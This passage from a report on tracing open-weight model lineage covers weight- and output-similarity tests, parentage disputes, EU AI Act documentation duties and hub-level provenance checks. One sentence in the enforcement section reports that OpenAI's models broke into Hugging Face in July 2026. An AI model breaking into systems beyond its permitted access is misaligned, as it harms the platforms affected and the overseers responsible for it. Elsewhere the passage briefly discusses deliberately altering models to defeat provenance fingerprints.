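Even so, modelDNA labeled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" instead of confirming that it was a merge. It confirms a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, and for Monarch-7B the mixture removed 22%. A fine-tune that isn't a merge can reach about 25%, because adding any second model improves the fit a little. A lower threshold would identify more real merges but also mislabel some fine-tunes.

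The method also needs the right list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B comes from Monarch-7B, and the tool attributed 100% of the weights to Monarch-7B when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool assigned 44% to one of them, which would be misleading if read as the model's recipe. Similarly, if the storytelling model is left off the list because nobody suspects it, the fit cannot reveal that it is one of C's parents.

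### A tool from Cisco

Cisco's free tool, Model Provenance Kit, can compare two models directly or search a database for relatives of one model. It first compares architectures. If the result is unclear, it combines five measurements of the models' weights into a score from 0 to 1. The measurements include a comparison of the relationships between token vectors and a direct comparison of the weights in corresponding layers.

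According to Cisco's own figures, the tool misclassified 4 of 111 model pairs (55 related and 56 unrelated) at a threshold of 0.70. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or completely rebuilding a vocabulary. The tool correctly classified Llama 2 as unrelated to OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but was trained independently. This case also shows why the first stage needs care. Cisco writes that models with identical architecture specifications can be confidently classified as related, but independently trained models can have identical specifications too.

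The database initially covered about 150 base models from more than 45 families. These probably include many of the most common bases, but Chen and colleagues found more than 25,000 families on Hugging Face. If the tool finds no match, the model may still come from a base missing from the database.

In *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Cisco and VAIL applied their tools to Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Llama, and others on its own base models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers measured what share of its closest relatives were Qwen models. Cisco's tool compared weights across a catalog of 184 models, while VAIL's compared outputs across 1,159.

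| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share by weights | Qwen share by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| For comparison, Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods recovered the documented order. Models built on Nvidia's own bases resembled Qwen more than expected in their outputs but not in their weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the different catalogs. They also caution that these are average patterns and that similarity alone doesn't prove one model descends from another.

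They count formal distillation as a provenance link, whereas Zhu and colleagues, like Thakur and Khoury, treat a distilled model as independent if it was trained from scratch. The studies' error rates are therefore hard to compare, because a result that is correct under one definition may be wrong under the other.

### Parents, children and siblings

Similarity scores don't show which of two models came first. If a weight is 1.00 in one model and 1.20 in the other, the difference is 0.20 whichever model is the parent. Two fine-tunes of the same model also resemble each other, although neither came from the other.

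Adding a third model to the comparison helps only partly. Suppose B and E are separate fine-tunes of A, and the total change in weights from A is 3 units for B and 4 for E. Changes from separate training runs are usually almost at right angles, so B and E are about √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart. A is the closest model to both, which suggests that it sits between them in the family tree. But the distances would be the same if someone had fine-tuned B to make A and then fine-tuned A to make E. If A were missing from the comparison, B and E would still look related, and somebody could easily mistake one for the other's parent.

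*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives two reasons to determine which of two related models came from the other. A developer checking whether a license's terms apply to a model has to know which models it descends from, and some backdoor detection methods work less well without the base model's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir describe earlier research that reconstructed directed family trees from large collections of models, but undocumented merges and distillation remained a problem in that work.

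Upload dates can often settle which of two related models is the parent. If model A was on the hub a year before model B, A is the more likely parent. But the upload date is not always the training date, and a publisher could release an old internal model after its descendants.

### Heavy retraining and deliberate disguise

Some tests tolerate more retraining than others. Zhu and colleagues still found an extremely strong link between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, while Thakur and Khoury's score for the same pair fell to about a third of its usual value. Structural changes can cause more trouble. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers but came from a model with 32, and modelDNA returned "no match" because it can't yet align models of different depths. It did report the layer mismatch, so a user would know not to treat the result as proof that the models are unrelated.

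Most of these tests work best when a publisher has simply left the base model field empty. A publisher who wants to hide a model's origins may alter the model to defeat the tests. Nikolić and colleagues did not test such changes. Thakur and Khoury's score withstood the rearrangements they tried, and Zhu and colleagues' robust test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but neither result covers every possible attack. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had considered robust, and they do not claim that modelDNA can withstand an attacker willing to do extensive retraining.

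### Searching through many possible parents

A test that works well on one suspected parent can produce mostly wrong answers in a large search. Suppose the app's developer compares D with 1,000 candidates, using a test that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. The expected number of false matches is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

A test with a 1% false positive rate, run against 1,000 unrelated models, will produce about 10 false matches on average. If it also finds one real parent, only about one match in 11 is correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

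The developer could keep the chance of any false match below 5% by requiring a p-value of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 for each candidate. Zhu and colleagues' faster test easily produces p-values that small for related models. Their test with reordered copies would need at least 19,999 copies per comparison, and Thakur and Khoury's method would need 19,999 independently trained models, which is impractical. Nikolić and colleagues reduce the problem by finding the candidate most similar to the suspect, then testing whether it is significantly closer than all the others.

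When developer A announces a flaw, the app's developer can avoid most of this problem by comparing D with A alone instead of searching the whole hub. In Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, precision was close to 100% when the tester already had a particular parent in mind.

### Disputes over parentage

Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is a fairly clear case. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models with the same architecture had p-values above 0.5. This is overwhelming evidence that Miqu and Llama 2 share weights. The test does not show which model derives from the other, but Meta had released Llama 2 before the leak, so Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2.

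The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was harder to resolve. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer of both models, then compared the resulting curves. The curves had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's analysis later went offline.

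The comparison with unrelated models made the accusation more serious, since 0.927 means little without it. But each curve reduces the millions of weights in a layer to one value, and similar training methods might conceivably produce similar curves without any copying. A test that compares individual hidden units would probably provide stronger evidence, but according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun even the original analysis.

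Several recent disputes concern distillation instead. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Chinese robotics startup JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its AI systems. The following month, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK, 2026) covered allegations that the two Chinese companies had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

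Comparing weights cannot settle these accusations, because distillation doesn't copy weights. Similar outputs would also be weak evidence, since Wu and colleagues found strong similarities between models that had only training data in common. Better evidence would probably come from the accusing company's records of who sent its model large numbers of prompts, or from the accused company's training data.

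## Who is required to keep the record and pass it on

Statistical tests can fill some gaps in the record, but each developer in the chain knew what model it started from and could have recorded it. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to document their models for others. In the running example, the Act requires almost nothing that would help the app's developer.

### What the original developer owes

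The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other developers can build into products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

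A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × weights × training tokens. Suppose A has 7 billion weights and developer A trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

so A counts as a general-purpose model. A model with half a billion weights would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. Qwen1.5-0.5B, the root of the largest family that Chen and colleagues found on the hub, is therefore probably too small to be covered.

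The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading a model to a hub can count as putting it on the market even if the download is free, but the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity.

| Duty of the provider | Who gets the information | Applies to free and open-source models |
|---|---|---|
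| Keep technical documentation on training and testing | The AI Office, on request | No |
| Document the model for developers who build it into AI systems | Those developers | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | – | Yes |
| Summarize the content used for training | The public | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | – | No |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The second duty is the most relevant to downstream developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the model's acceptable use policy, technical specifications and training data origins. Providers must offer it without being asked and keep it up to date, but they owe it to developers of AI systems, such as apps. Read literally, this excludes developer B, who wants to make another model.

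Developer A probably doesn't have to give the record to anyone. The exemption for free and open-source models applies if the license lets everyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment, and the weights, architecture and information on usage are public. A license that forbids commercial use would not qualify, but A's license probably would despite its ban on surveillance, because the European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

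The Act justifies the exemption partly by treating a model with public weights and usage information as highly transparent. This is a weak reason for dropping the documentation, since a reader can't tell from the weights how the model will behave or where it came from. The Commission accepts that an open release may not reveal the training data either, which is why the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory.

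To keep the exemption, developer A has to publish the model's capabilities and limitations. A known flaw arguably counts as a limitation, but developer A would not have to tell B's developer about it.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would exceed this, at 3.6 × 10²⁵. Its provider would have to provide all the documentation and report serious incidents. Those reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, so downstream developers might not learn about the incidents.

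### When a modifier takes on duties

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects what the model can do or how risky it is. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

B has as many weights as A, so we can compare their compute by comparing tokens. If the medical texts contain 100 million tokens and developer B trained on them once, the fine-tuning took one hundred-thousandth of A's training compute. To cross the threshold, developer B would have needed about 3.3 trillion tokens. Developers who can't find out or estimate the original compute can instead use a fixed threshold, which for a model like A is a third of 10²³ FLOP. B's fine-tuning used about 1/8,000 of that.

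Developer D did no training, so D is also well below the threshold. Developer C's status is less clear. Averaging two models takes almost no compute, but when the Commission estimates a model's cumulative training compute, it includes the training behind any merged weights. If that rule also applied to modifiers, the storytelling model's entire training might count as part of the change to B, and C could become a provider through a merge that took only a few minutes. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, but the guidelines do not clearly rule it out.

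The test also applies to each modifier separately. If three developers in a row each add training worth 20% of A's original compute, none of them reaches the one-third threshold, even though the last model has had 60% more training compute than A.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold may have little to document, because the duties cover only the modification and the same exemption presumably applies if the new model is free and open-source. The modifier would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the added data. For B, that summary would at least include the medical texts, which its model card leaves out.

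| Who | Position under the guidelines | Documentation owed to the next developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Provider, probably exempt as open-source | None beyond the public usage information |
| Developer B | Modifier, far below the threshold | None |
| Developer C | Modifier, probably below the threshold | None |
| Developer D | Modifier who did no training | None |
| The hub | Host of other people's models | None |

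No link in the chain, then, comes with a duty to tell the next developer what the model was made from.

### The app's developer and the hospital

The app's developer becomes the provider of an AI system by building D into a product. AI systems have their own rules, and the strictest are for high-risk systems. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that an amendment called the AI Omnibus has postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. If the app is part of a regulated medical product, the later date would probably apply. The other changes 高 describes concern AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material, and don't affect the one-third threshold.

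The Commission says that developers of AI systems need a good understanding of the underlying model to meet their own obligations. The app's developer will therefore need information that nobody upstream has to provide. It could ask for this information in a contract, but a company that downloads a free model from a stranger usually doesn't have one. It can also choose a model with a better record, which may be its most practical way to apply pressure.

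A hospital that uses the app is a "deployer" under the Act. It may have to tell people about certain uses of AI, such as emotion recognition or deepfakes, but these notices don't cover where a model came from. The hospital can still ask its supplier for a bill of materials before buying.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, and order a provider to fix or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include many of the base models people still build on.

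The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the Office expected providers to have already checked whether the rules cover their models and drafted the documentation. By November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

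The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, the Office will probably concentrate on large providers. There are more than three million models, too many for it to look into their origins, and most of their publishers have no obligations to it.

Downstream companies now have a channel for reporting providers that fail to supply proper documentation. The app's developer could use it against a company that sells access to a closed model. It would not help with D, because nobody in that chain has broken a duty to document the model.

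Regulators can also be among the last to hear about a problem. 高 quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, as saying that the EU learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The position in the United States

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) is the main study of open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

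The study covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose serious security risks, so A would have been too small. NTIA suggested encouraging standards and, if appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures. None of its main recommendations would have required publishers to name a model's parents. President Biden ordered the study in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as policy.

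Two of its observations still apply. Restrictions in AI licenses can be hard to enforce, and removing a model from a hub doesn't stop people who have already downloaded it from sharing it elsewhere.

### What the hub could require and check

When a developer uploads a model to a repository that somebody else hosts, the European Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider. Hugging Face therefore has none of these duties for models that other people upload, though it is in the best position to collect the record.

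Publishers can leave the base model, dataset and license fields empty. Hugging Face could require an answer in each field before it makes a model public, and it could check some answers because it has the files. Comparing hashes would identify exact copies. Comparing configuration files would catch some mistaken claims, such as when a model listed as a quantization has a different number of layers from its declared parent. For a fine-tune or a merge, Hugging Face could compare a sample of the weights with those of the declared parent.

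The computing cost would be modest. With Bin Adil and Aamir's two-minute tool, checking the roughly 27,300 models that publishers added each week in 2025 would take

27,300 × 2 minutes ≈ 910 hours,

which six ordinary computers could manage. Only about 7,400 of those models had a declared parent. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of honest declarations, the hub would have around 74 publishers a week to contact. Searching for undeclared parents would produce many more false matches.

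The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reaches a similar conclusion about methods for tracing models. The institute considers these methods useful even though people can evade them with some effort, much like fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It expects the main barrier to adoption to be implementing the methods and integrating them with the platforms that distribute models. This is its researchers' judgment, not a measured result, but the rough calculation above supports it. A tool that each developer has to find, install and run will reach far fewer people than a check the hub runs on every upload.

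The hub could also send warnings, since it records which models name A as a parent and which accounts published them. When developer A marks a version as flawed, the hub could notify the owners of every declared descendant. In the example, only developer B would get the message, because C's base model field is empty and so neither C nor D is linked to A. A check at upload might have detected that C's weights resemble B's and prompted developer C to confirm the link. The warning could then have reached developers C and D, since D already names C.

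For the largest family on the hub, a single notice would go to the owners of more than 32,000 models, many of whom have probably abandoned them. The app's developer published nothing on the hub, so it would get a notice only if the hub let anyone subscribe to warnings about a model and its ancestors.

### Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face

Any such change may soon depend on Nvidia. On 3 September 2026, its chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Stockholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion in equity would go toward keeping employees, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*.

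Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

Huang promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. The announcement says Nvidia could help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation, but it contains no commitment to signatures or records of parentage.

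Nvidia has some reason to improve the record, because companies that trust open-weight models may buy more chips to run them. It already signs its own models in its NGC catalog. But if the hub started checking parentage, Nvidia, as its owner, would be judging its own models and those of its competitors. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models, and it built some of them on Qwen and Llama. Publishing the method and letting outsiders rerun the checks would reduce this conflict of interest.

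### The case for making publishers name the parents

Someone who fine-tunes a model knows which model they started from and can record it in seconds. Working it out later is much harder. But the record mostly helps strangers who later use or build on the model, and many publishers already lack the time to complete their model cards.

Some developers also have a reason not to name a parent model. If developer C named B as a parent, readers could see that A's surveillance ban might apply to C. Developer C loses nothing by leaving the field empty and avoids awkward questions. Original developers have more to gain from a complete record, since companies like Alibaba advertise how many models people have built on theirs, but they can't fill in other people's model cards.

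In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for any harm. A required declaration would show whom to ask, though it would not settle who is responsible. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, requiring definite license terms from every publisher also kept those terms traceable over much longer chains.

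A simple rule could accept three answers: the exact version of each parent, "trained from scratch", or "unknown".

### Objections to a mandatory declaration

A Commission spokesperson defended the one-third threshold by saying that businesses making small changes "should not be unduly burdened with all of the obligations", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. This is a good argument against asking a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend to write full technical documentation. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a single field that identifies the base model, especially since fine-tuning software has to load that model and could record its name and hash automatically.

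A rule could also apply only to popular models, because about 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads. But it could then exempt the parent of a popular model. If D had a million downloads and B had fifty, exempting B would leave a gap in the record that D's users depend on.

Publishers who are required to declare a model's origin may enter a false answer just to complete the form. Allowing "unknown" removes most of the reason to guess, and comparing the weights would expose many wrongly named parents. A false claim that a model was trained from scratch is harder to catch, because the hub would have to search for the real parent. Even so, a required answer is more informative than an empty field, and if it is found to be false, the hub has a specific statement to act on.

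Publishers who dislike the rule can release their models elsewhere. NTIA notes that Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single company controls. But most publishers want people to find their models, and Hugging Face has more than 18 million users. A short form probably wouldn't drive many publishers away, but a long one might.

The people most likely to leave a hub over its rule are those with something to hide, and the rule would not apply to them elsewhere. A legal duty could still apply, at least on paper, because the EU's rules cover models that reach its market through any download site, online service or physical copy. But that duty would be hard to enforce against an anonymous account in another country. For ordinary publishers, a hub's rule would probably work better than a law, because the hub can refuse the upload.

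No rule can update models that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn from everyone who had it. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that developers can't take back released weights, but points out that stopping further downloads still slows their spread.

A rule for new uploads would nevertheless cover much of the hub fairly quickly. At least 43% of the public models on the hub in October 2026 had been there for 16 months or less. For older models, the hub could run its own comparisons and label the results as inferred, so that readers don't mistake them for the publisher's own statements. Neither measure would cover copies inside apps, so the app's developer would still have to look up D's record and decide whether to replace the model on people's phones.
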